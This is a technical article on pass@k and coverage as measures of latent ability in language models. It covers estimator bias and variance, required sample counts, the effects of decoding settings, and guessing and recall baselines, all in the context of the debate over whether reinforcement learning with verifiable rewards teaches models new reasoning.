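# Pass@k and coverage as evidence of latent ability in language models

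## What pass@k measures and why it is read as hidden ability

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers a language model samples for a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Researchers working on code generation introduced the measure between 2019 and 2021 to find out how useful a program-writing system would be to someone who could test its output. Since 2025, some researchers have taken a high pass@k at large k, meaning hundreds or thousands of attempts, as evidence that a model already has an ability it rarely shows. This interpretation is central to much of the dispute over reinforcement learning, the training method behind current reasoning models. The dispute is about whether the training teaches a model anything new or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

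A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, and each complete answer is called a sample. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a low temperature, nearly all draws are the most likely tokens, while at a higher temperature unlikely tokens are drawn more often. Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before the final answer, so two samples can reach the same answer through completely different reasoning.

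A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict large amounts of text but has not yet had any reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples answers to problems, a program called the grader scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring samples more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In mathematics, the grader compares the final answer with an answer key. For code, it uses unit tests, which run the model's code on fixed inputs and check the outputs. The grader does not check the chain of thought.

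Now fix a model, a prompt and the sampling settings. For each problem, let p be the success rate: the probability that the grader accepts a single sample. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = the average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. As k grows, the term for each problem climbs towards 1 if p is above zero and stays at 0 if p = 0. Researchers therefore often call pass@k at large k "coverage" and read it as the share of problems a model can solve at all. They can't observe p directly, so they have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples.

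*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems that show how the formula behaves. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, solves them with probability p = 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample, for an average accuracy of 36%. With 100 samples each, Codex is almost certain to solve the first two at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 is 80%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the two problems that Codex usually fails. At k = 1,000, the problem with p = 0.005 adds almost as much to the score as the one with p = 0.9.

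### From code generation to repeated sampling

Pass@k descends from a measure in *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which presented a system for translating line-by-line pseudocode into working C++ programs. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the share of test cases in which the system found an acceptable program within B trials, where a trial meant compiling and running one candidate. The system searched through combinations of candidate lines without random sampling, starting from the most probable and using compiler errors to avoid bad ones. Allowing 100 trials raised the success rate to 44.7%, from about 25% for the single most likely translation. The measure described how well the search performed within a limit on trials, and Kulal and colleagues did not need to make any claim about the translation model's hidden ability.

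Chen and colleagues credit that work with pass@k but replaced the search with random samples. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100. They gave a practical justification, that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes the tests roughly approximates how programmers revise code and fix bugs. They also noted that pass@k assumes the sample is chosen by someone who already knows the unit tests, unlike a user of an autocomplete tool.

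They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. Higher temperatures produce more varied samples, which helps at large k because only one sample has to be right. A pass@k score therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings, and changing the temperature alone can change the score.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) extended the procedure to 10,000 samples per problem and introduced the term "coverage". DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, solved 15.9% of the software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one sample and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The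 paper treated coverage as one half of a practical question. The other half was precision, the ability to pick the correct sample from those generated, and the results there were much worse. On the MATH benchmark, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best selection method tested improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

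The title "Large Language Monkeys" alludes to the monkeys who eventually type out Shakespeare. Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage. Coverage can therefore distinguish between such models only at a finite k.

### The inference from coverage to ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the claim about hidden ability prominent in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They extended pass@k from code to every task with a grader, and said explicitly that they were not measuring practical usefulness. They argue that average accuracy can underrate a model, since a model may fail a hard problem in a few attempts and still be capable of solving it. If any of k samples is correct, they count the problem as "within its potential scope". If RLVR teaches new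 reasoning, they expect the trained model to have more problems within its scope than the base model. So if the base model catches up with or overtakes the trained model at large k, they conclude that it had the ability all along and RLVR only made it surface more often.

An obvious objection is that even random typing would produce a correct answer given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues respond on their paper's project page that random typing would hit a particular correct solution with a probability of about 1 in V^L, where V is the size of the vocabulary (some 30,000 tokens) and L is the length of the answer (over 200 tokens), whereas base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 samples. The difference also matters for training, because RLVR can only reinforce answers that it samples. A correct answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000 might turn up in a large training run, but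 one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion almost certainly would not. This is a good reply to the objection, and it establishes that the model's chance of success on each sample is not negligible, but it leaves open what kind of success is being counted.

The main experiments pair base models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. Both models in a pair receive the same prompt, with no worked examples, and sample at a temperature of 0.6. On the mathematics benchmarks, the RLVR versions lead at k = 1, but the base models overtake them at some k in the tens or hundreds, called the crossover. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in code generation and visual reasoning, but those comparisons isolate the effect of RLVR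 on models that were already tuned, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, rather than on base models.

The pass@k curves of a base model and an RLVR model can cross even in a simple case. Suppose that, out of ten problems, the RLVR model solves six with p = 0.8 and never solves the other four, while the base model solves eight with p = 0.05 and never solves the other two. At k = 1, the RLVR model leads by 48% to 4%. The base model is ahead from k = 28, and its curve levels off at 80%, compared with 60% for the RLVR model.

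Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH and measured it as training progressed. They used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sample against the others for the same problem. Results are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
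| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The result is clearest on the 821 Omni-MATH test problems, where accuracy nearly triples but coverage at 256 samples falls by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems.

Results are less consistent on MATH500, which served as a test outside the training distribution. After 150 steps the trained model is a point above the base model at k = 256, and it drops below only with longer training. When Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms, with GRPO represented by the 150-step model, all six finished above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, with scores from 96.4 to 97.4. Three of the six were also ahead on the Omni-MATH test set, by at most 0.6 points. These margins amount to a handful of problems, and MATH500 leaves little room above 96%, so they are no evidence that RLVR widened coverage.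 But they don't fit the paper's statement that base models "consistently surpass" RLVR models as k increases. The tables consistently support a weaker claim, that RLVR multiplies pass@1 and hardly raises pass@256, though the longer GRPO run does show a clear loss of coverage.

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and RLVR might behave differently at larger scale. In the slides for their NeurIPS 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues reported what they called a preliminary experiment, in which their conclusion also held for Magistral Medium, a much stronger model that Mistral trained with RLVR alone. On the project page, they deny claiming that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model can do, and say that more data and larger models could change the outcome.

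The NeurIPS award committee (2025), which made the paper a runner-up for best paper, stated the conclusion with fewer reservations than the paper itself. It wrote that RLVR improves sampling efficiency without expanding "the reasoning capacity already present in base models". Besides plotting pass@k curves, Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning themselves, compared which problems each model solved, and measured the probability the base model assigns to the RLVR model's answers. But their argument rests mainly on the curves, and whether the curves show reasoning capacity depends on how the model reaches its rare correct answers.

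### Sound and unsound successes

The grader accepts a correct final answer however the model reached it. The success rate on a problem is therefore p = s + g, where s is the probability of a sound success (an accepted sample with correct reasoning) and g is the probability of an unsound one (an accepted sample without correct reasoning). Pass@k depends on s and g only through their sum.

Suppose one model has s = 0.002 and g = 0 on a hard problem, so it works the problem out once in 500 samples on average. A second model has s = 0 and g = 0.002, so it never works the problem out but writes down the right number just as often. Both have a pass@1024 of 1 − 0.998^1024, or about 87%, even though only the first has a hidden ability in any interesting sense.

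The split also affects how to interpret the crossover. Suppose RLVR makes the second model repeat one wrong answer in every sample. Its g drops to zero and its pass@1024 on that problem falls from 87% to 0%, although the model has lost no skill. A fall in coverage after training could therefore be a loss of sound successes, lucky ones, or both, and the curve doesn't show which.

Unsound successes have several sources, the most familiar of which is guessing. Guessing works best when the range of possible answers is small. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues concede that pass@1024 can be noisy there. A result from Brown and colleagues suggests that some graders are much easier to satisfy by guessing than others. Pythia-160M, a very small model by current standards, went from 0.27% on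 MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On competitive programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests, every model in the Pythia family scored zero with the same budget. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. They may well be right, but a short final answer is also much easier to guess than a working program.

Flawed reasoning can also reach the right answer. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions by a base model as examples of correct reasoning, and one of them contains two arithmetic errors. The method is sound, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 (the sum is 2,024), then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 (the sum is 905). When it subtracts the second total from the first, the two errors of 100 cancel, and its final answer, 73, is correct. Whether this solution belongs under s or g is a matter of judgement, and anyone sorting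 samples into the two will face a number of such cases.

Recall is a third source. The problem may have appeared in the pretraining data, in which case the model can reproduce the answer without solving anything. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand for this reason, after finding more than ten public code repositories with solutions to problems from a single competition site. The grader can also be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, so some solutions passed by chance. Drawing more samples gives more opportunities for this to happen.

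Yue and colleagues treat the code benchmarks as an important answer to the guessing objection, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests and the base models overtook the RL-trained models there too. This is strong evidence that guessing isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out recall or faulty tests. Yue and colleagues also cite MATH500, whose answers include roots and fractions that are hard to guess. This supports their case less, because all six algorithms in their own comparison stayed above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256.

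Pass@k can also err in the opposite direction, by missing a skill that a model has. A model that fails a problem in every sample might solve it if sampled more. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported four AIME problems that its RLVR-trained model solved and the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did not solve in 64 samples. Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model (a distilled model, trained on another model's reasoning) and found correct solutions with correct chains of thought for all four problems, three within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. The prompt can hide a skill as well. Base models given no worked examples often produce unformatted or nonsensical text, and a prompt with examples might have raised p on many problems.

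Graders also reject correct work. In Brown and colleagues' sample of grade-school problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at only one problem, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. In the competitive programming set, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the problem's own tests.

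## Estimating pass@k: bias, variance and how many samples are needed

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples for a problem and count the c samples that the grader accepts. A standard formula makes the estimate correct on average, but the estimate is least precise at the large values of k on which the argument about latent ability depends.

### The subset estimator

Chen and colleagues estimated pass@k by drawing n samples once and using every possible group of k among them. One could also estimate pass@5, for example, by repeatedly drawing five new samples and noting whether any was correct, but this would take a great many samples.

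There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k samples out of n. A group contains no correct sample only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The share of groups with at least one correct sample is therefore

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k samples failed, every group of k samples contains a success and the estimate is 1. Researchers score a benchmark by averaging the estimates over its problems.

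The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) give a short proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Any single group consists of k independent samples, so it contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the true pass@k. Different groups overlap and so are not independent, but the average of quantities with the same expected value has that expected value even when they are dependent.

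With n = 10 samples, c = 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five. Of these, 56 contain only incorrect samples, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

For realistic n the binomial coefficients become too large to compute directly. C(2048, 1024) has 615 digits, and ordinary floating-point numbers stop at about 308. The remedy is to cancel common factors first. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write the ratio as a product of k fractions:

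C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

Each fraction is the chance that the next sample picked is a failure, given that all the earlier ones were. The same ratio equals the product of (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n, which has only c factors and is quicker to compute when successes are rare. In the example, the product is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 0.222, so the estimate is again 0.778.

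### Why the obvious shortcut is too low

The plug-in estimate replaces p with the observed success rate c/n, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With the same numbers, this is 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672. This is equivalent to drawing k of the recorded samples with replacement, so one recorded failure can count several times as if it were a new attempt.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because of Jensen's inequality. For k of 2 or more, the curve 1 − (1 − x)^k flattens as x increases. When the inputs to such a curve vary, the average output is lower than the output at the average input. The observed rate c/n varies around an average of p, so the plug-in estimate averages less than 1 − (1 − p)^k.

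If p is exactly 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672. Averaged over all the values c can take in ten samples, the subset estimate is also 0.672, while the plug-in estimate is 0.594. In the example, where c = 2, the plug-in estimate is right and the subset estimate is too high, but ten samples give exactly two successes only 30% of the time.

This bias would affect a base model more than its RLVR version. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 samples, the subset estimate at k = 1,024 is 1 and the plug-in estimate is 0.63. A base model with many such problems would lose a good deal of measured coverage, while an RLVR model that solves its problems hundreds of times would lose almost none. With the plug-in estimate, the crossover would therefore occur at a larger k or not at all.

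The subset estimator requires n to be at least k, and so does any other unbiased estimator of pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis derive this limit from a theorem of Kolmogorov's. An estimator assigns a number to each possible value of c, and the expected value of that number is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The true pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. If n is smaller than k, the two polynomials cannot agree for every p, so every estimator is biased for at least some problems.

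### Variance, and the trouble with k = n

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. For a fixed k and a large n, Walder and Karkhanis show that the variance of the estimate for one problem is approximately

k² p (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n.

The variance falls as 1/n, so halving the standard error (the typical size of the error) takes four times as many samples. The factor in (1 − p) reflects how much any one sample matters. Within a group of k, a success changes the result only if the other k − 1 samples all fail. This almost never happens on a problem the model solves easily, so the estimate barely moves.

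For a problem with p = 0.01, the true pass@100 is 0.63. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.04 with 10,000 samples and about 0.12 with 1,000. With only 100 samples, so that n = k, the approximate formula gives a standard error of 0.37, but the true value is 0.48. The formula underestimates the error here because it assumes that n is much larger than k.

Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact expression for the variance that holds for every n. It shows that the extra noise depends on how many samples two randomly chosen groups of size k have in common. If n is much larger than k, most pairs of groups share few samples, and their errors partly cancel in the average. As k approaches n, the groups become nearly identical. At k = n, the only group is the full set of samples, so there is no averaging across groups.

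The estimate for each problem is then 1 if the model succeeded at least once and 0 otherwise. If the problem's true pass@k is Q, the variance is Q(1 − Q). This peaks at 0.25 when Q = 0.5, which is the largest variance possible for any estimate between 0 and 1.

Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k they plot, so the least reliable part of their curves is the right-hand end, where readers look to see which model is ahead and by how much. At n = k = 1,024, a problem with a success rate between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 450 has a true pass@k between 10% and 90%, so whether it counts as solved is largely a matter of luck. The argument about hidden ability concerns problems like these, where successes are rare. A crossover at k in the tens is much better estimated, because n is many times k. Each curve looks smooth even at the right-hand end because all its points come from the same n samples,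 so the smoothness is not a sign of precision.

The worst-case standard error depends on the number of problems. An AIME benchmark has 30. If each had a true pass@k of 50%, the standard error of the average at k = n would be 0.5/√30, or about 9 points. For the difference between two models, it would be about 13 points, or four problems. Few benchmarks come close to this worst case, because the model almost always solves many of the problems and almost never solves others. If ten of the 30 problems had a true pass@k of 50% and the rest were at 0% or 100%, the standard error for one model would be about 5 points.

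In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated worst-case margins of error for their experiments and recommended drawing two to four times as many samples as the largest k. The table gives 95% margins in percentage points. The n = 4k margins and the 500-problem margin for n = 2k come from the paper, and the others follow from the same calculation.

| Samples per problem | 30 problems (AIME) | 500 problems (MATH500) |
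|---|---|---|
| n = k | ±18 | ±4.4 |
| n = 2k | ±12 | ±2.9 |
| n = 4k | ±8 | ±1.9 |

Following this advice at k = 1,024 would take 2,048 to 4,096 samples per problem. A researcher who draws only 1,024 can still follow it by ending the curve at k = 256 or 512.

The same arithmetic helps separate real differences from noise in the results of Yue and colleagues. In their longest GRPO run, coverage at k = 256 fell by 5.2 points on 821 Omni-MATH problems. If n was also 256, the standard error of that difference is at most 2.5 points, so the fall is at least two standard errors. The leads of up to 0.6 points that some RLVR algorithms held over the base model on the same test are well within the noise. On MATH500, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 1.1 points, about the size of the biggest RLVR lead there. The six algorithms' leads on MATH500 are also not independent, because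 every comparison uses the same base-model estimate, and one unlucky set of base-model samples would raise all the leads.

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also proposes pass@k as a low-variance way to follow a model's progress during pretraining, and gives the same approximate variance formula. But its main setting is k = n = 16, where each problem scores 0 or 1. For a problem with p = 0.05, the variance of that score is about 0.25, five times the variance of grading one sample. Pass@16 has the lower variance only on problems with p above roughly 0.12.

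Experiments by Wang and colleagues nonetheless favour pass@16. They measured how consistently scores rose during pretraining, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one. On MATH, the correlation was 0.42 for pass@1, averaged over 16 samples, and 0.50 for pass@16. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it was 0.50 for pass@1 and 0.72 for pass@16. These results are compatible with the variance formula, because a noisier score can still be a better guide to progress if training moves it further and more steadily. On multiple-choice tests the correlation fell as k grew. On MMLU, for example, it fell from 0.82 at k = 1 to 0.71 at k = 4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random guessing, and they score only a single answer on such tests.

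### Too few samples or too few problems

More samples reduce only one kind of uncertainty. They make it clearer how a model does on the problems in the benchmark, but leave open how it would do on other problems of the same kind. If M problems are a random selection from some larger population, the variance of the average score has two parts:

variance = (variation between problems + average sampling variance per problem) / M.

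Drawing more samples shrinks the second term in the brackets but does not change the first. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a benchmark of 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an average score of 0.48. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure is 0.073, nearly three times as large. Sampling noise alone would give a standard error of only about 0.020, so even unlimited attempts at those 20 tasks would leave most of the uncertainty.

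The same holds for pass@k, with each problem's pass@k in place of its success rate. If a model always solves 18 problems on a 30-problem benchmark and never solves the other 12, sampling noise is zero and coverage is exactly 60%. As an estimate of coverage on similar problems, that 60% still has a standard error of about 9 points.

The relevant uncertainty depends on the claim. A claim that a base model solves more of last year's AIME than its RLVR version only has to account for sampling noise. A claim that RLVR narrows mathematical reasoning in general also has to account for variation between problems, and it assumes that the benchmark resembles a random selection of problems. Competition organisers choose their problems deliberately, and drawing more samples per problem does not correct for an unrepresentative set.

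When two models attempt the same problems, researchers can compare them more precisely by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each problem. A hard problem lowers both scores, so much of the variation between problems cancels out. Researchers should then calculate the error bar from these differences.

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on about 500 business tasks that require using software tools. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the scenario. At k = 5 and k = 20, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference in pass@k included zero. They interpret this as fine-tuning making solvable tasks more reliable without extending coverage much. The data fit that interpretation, but the intervals are also consistent with a modest gain or loss in coverage.

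### What zero successes prove

When a model fails a problem in every sample, the estimate of pass@k is 0 for every k. The usual standard error formula, with c/n in place of p, also gives 0. Milletarì and Kundu warn against taking this as proof that the true success rate is zero.

A bound is easy to work out. If the success rate is p, all n samples fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

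p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Samples, all failures | Upper bound on p (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A success rate of 0.29% is effectively zero for predicting what a user would see in one attempt, but it matters for coverage because a problem with p = 0.29% has a true pass@1024 of 95%. So 1,024 straight failures are compatible with any true pass@1024 from 0 to 95%. One success in 1,024 samples is hardly more informative, since the 95% interval for the true pass@1024 then runs from 2.5% to 99.6%.

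Large benchmarks avoid this by averaging, since lucky and unlucky results on different problems tend to cancel, but averaging does not help with claims about individual problems. If a hundred problems all had p = 0.29%, the model would fail about five of them in all 1,024 samples, and someone who inspected only those five might conclude that the model could not solve them. Similarly, 64 failures on each of four AIME problems had only shown that p was probably below about 5%, and all four were solved when Yue and colleagues drew more samples.

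A Bayesian analysis replaces the bound with a probability distribution for p. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p was before any sampling, and updates it with the observed counts. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 1, the updated distribution after c successes in n samples is a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1. For n = 10 and c = 2, this gives an expected pass@5 of 0.705, between the plug-in and subset estimates.

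With zero successes, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Under the uniform prior, the expected pass@1024 is still 50% after 1,024 failures. Under a prior that places most problems near p = 0, such as a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1, it is about 7%. The difference comes entirely from what the analyst assumed about problems that the model rarely or never solves.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian replacement for ranking models by pass@k, with intervals for the underlying success rates, according to Milletarì and Kundu. Ranking by success rate is a sensible way to find out which model is better in ordinary use, but it doesn't measure coverage. Under a uniform prior, the expected success rate after c correct samples out of n is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so with equal n it ranks models on any given problem in the same order as plain accuracy.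 A model gains almost nothing in this ranking from a few hard problems that it solves once in a thousand samples.

### Estimating beyond the number of samples

Since no unbiased estimate exists for k above n, predicting pass@1000 from 50 samples requires an assumption about how success rates vary across problems. The simplest common choice is the beta-binomial model. It treats each problem's p as a draw from a beta distribution with two shape parameters, α and β, which an algorithm fits to the success counts of the whole benchmark. Once they are known, pass@k follows for any k:

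pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard function that any statistics package can compute.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, extend this to mixtures of up to four beta distributions, which can describe a benchmark with, for example, a cluster of easy problems and a cluster of very hard ones. They choose the number of distributions using a statistical criterion that penalises complexity. They tested the method on 104 model-benchmark combinations with 80 recorded attempts per problem. In each test, they gave the method a small random subset of the attempts and compared its predictions with the estimates from all 80.

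One of their measures was the average of pass@1 to pass@k. With ten attempts per problem and k = 60, the plug-in estimate of this average was off by 5.1 points and the mixture estimate by 2.9. The mixture did best on the benchmark with 3,600 science questions, where it had many more problems to fit the distribution to. Once the number of attempts reached k, the subset estimator was more accurate than the mixture on every benchmark they tested, and they recommend using it whenever n is large enough.

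Small benchmarks still leave a lot of uncertainty. On AIME 2025, with 30 problems and five attempts each, the 95% intervals contained the 80-attempt value for all 20 models tested, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. The test went only up to k = 60, so it supports using a handful of attempts to predict results for a few dozen, but not using a hundred to predict results for thousands.

For a single problem with success probability p, the chance of failing k times in a row falls exponentially, as (1 − p)^k. If p follows a beta distribution across problems, the average share still unsolved after k samples falls much more slowly at large k, approximately in proportion to k^(−α). The exponent of this power law, α, depends only on how densely problems cluster near p = 0.

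The unsolved share declines slowly because of the problems with very small p. Problems with a moderate success rate are usually solved within a few samples, so those left at large k are increasingly the hard ones. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, the unsolved share is 22.5% after 100 samples, 11.3% after 1,000 and 5.7% after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in samples roughly halves it. Brown and colleagues fitted power laws directly to coverage curves, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) later developed this kind of explanation. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) then used the distribution of problem difficulty to predict pass@k from fewer samples.

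Models that fit a beta distribution to the per-problem success rate p are awkward to use as evidence of hidden ability, because they assume that the language model can eventually solve every problem. A beta distribution puts no probability mass at exactly p = 0, so the fitted curve always approaches 100% as k grows. A different statistical model could set p = 0 for a share of problems, and its curve would level off below 100%.

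Ordinary amounts of data can't distinguish problems a model never solves from problems it solves extremely rarely. Suppose that a tenth of the problems on one benchmark have p = 0, and that on another the same tenth have p = 1 in a million. With 1,000 samples per problem, the model has a 0.1% chance of solving any given problem in the second group, so the two benchmarks will almost certainly produce the same results. With ten million samples per problem, however, coverage of that tenth is zero on the first benchmark and nearly complete on the second. Dewasurendra studies these limits formally in *Extrapolation Is an Assumption* (2026), as Milletarì and Kundu note. An extrapolated curve can be useful for planning how many samples to draw, but it is weak evidence that a model "can" solve problems it has never solved, because the successes it predicts come from the assumed shape of the distribution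 of p near zero.

### Pass@k belongs to a model and its decoding settings

All of these calculations take p as fixed, but p depends on the sampling settings. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so every sample is the same and pass@1000 equals pass@1. Top-p, another common setting, keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability such as 0.95. This rules out some correct answers that the model could otherwise produce. The prompt also changes p, as does the maximum answer length if it cuts some solutions short.

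The random seed affects which samples are drawn but not p. At n = k = 1,024, a problem with p = 0.0007 counts as solved under about half of all seeds.

Fang and colleagues give an example of how much decoding alone can change results. They worked with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and can fill in the tokens in any order, so a decoding rule has to set which positions are filled first. One common rule picks the positions where the model is most confident, and another picks them at random. Their own method also takes into account how promising the possible continuations are. They applied all three to LLaDA-8B-Instruct at the same temperature. Results on MATH500 are percentages, with 32 samples per problem.

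| Decoding method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident position first | 34.9 | 46.5 |
| Random position | 25.1 | 63.0 |
| Fang and colleagues' method | 36.0 | 70.0 |

The confident rule beats the random one by almost 10 points at k = 1 and loses by more than 16 points at k = 16. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover between RLVR models and base models, but here both curves come from one model with fixed weights. A crossover can therefore arise purely from how widely the samples spread, without the model learning or forgetting anything.

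Fang and colleagues explain the effect by proving a limit on variety. If the software only accepts tokens to which the model gives at least 95% probability, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, it has the equivalent of fewer than 2.1 equally likely choices at each step. Low variety helps when the model gives a single answer, but hurts when it searches for a correct answer across many samples. On one AIME geometry problem, four other decoding rules failed in all 128 samples, while the new method found a correct solution using coordinates. Not all the additional successes were sound. On a problem about a tetrahedron, the new method reached the right answer with coordinates that didn't fit the given edge lengths, and Fang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the answer.

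Comparing base and RLVR models at the same temperature raises a similar concern. RLVR usually lowers the entropy of a model's output, meaning that probability is spread less evenly over possible next tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, an RLVR model therefore produces less varied samples than its base model, and some of its deficit at large k could come from the temperature setting.

Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. Its pass@k improved slightly at large k but remained below the base model's. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the gap. The test makes it unlikely that temperature alone produced their result, but models with equal entropy don't necessarily produce equally useful variety. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives, including bad ones,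 and need not restore the solution paths that the base model used.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) also found that temperature and top-p affected pass@k, and they urge caution about decoding settings in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, which introduced the Guru training data for six kinds of reasoning task. A fairer comparison would tune the settings separately for each model at each k, on problems outside the test set, as suggested by Chen and colleagues' finding that the best temperature rises with k. If both models share one setting, the curves compare them only under that setting, and the model with lower coverage at the largest k may have higher coverage under another.

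## How much guessing and recall alone can achieve

Coverage is evidence of ability only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a procedure that lacks the ability. A chance baseline is the pass@k of a procedure that produces answers without reading or solving the problem. At the values of k that matter for hidden ability, this baseline is high on several popular benchmarks, and some models score below it. Recall is harder to measure, but some models can complete benchmark problems from memory.

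### Guessing with and without repeats

Suppose that a problem has A possible answers and that a guesser picks one at random each time, with equal probability. Each guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/A, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − 1/A)^k.

A guesser who never repeats an answer does better. Its pass@k is k/A until k reaches A, and 100% from then on.

| Possible answers | Attempts | Independent guesses | Guesses without repeats |
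|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 10 | 94% | 100% |
| 10 (multiple choice) | 32 | 97% | 100% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 128 | 12% | 13% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 1,024 | 64% | 100% |

A uniform guesser with 1,024 independent guesses per problem would solve about 19 of the 30 problems in an AIME benchmark. Yue and colleagues also drew 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2024, and the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 problems while its RLVR version solved 19. A uniform guesser would solve 23 or more about one time in ten, so these totals alone can't rule out guessing.

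The base model does more than guess. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 5% or 11%, depending on the prompt format, while a uniform guesser would be right 0.1% of the time. The model must therefore get some of these problems right quite often. Guessing could still explain the problems it gets right only once or twice in a thousand samples.

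Language models also tend to repeat the same wrong answers rather than guess uniformly, so the table illustrates the danger but doesn't measure its size for real models. If a model gives the same wrong answer to an AIME problem in 95% of samples and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 integers, its chance of hitting the right answer in 1,024 samples is 5%, compared with 64% for a uniform guesser. Favouring certain answers can also raise a model's chance of success, if those answers are correct for many problems.

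### Multiple-choice benchmarks

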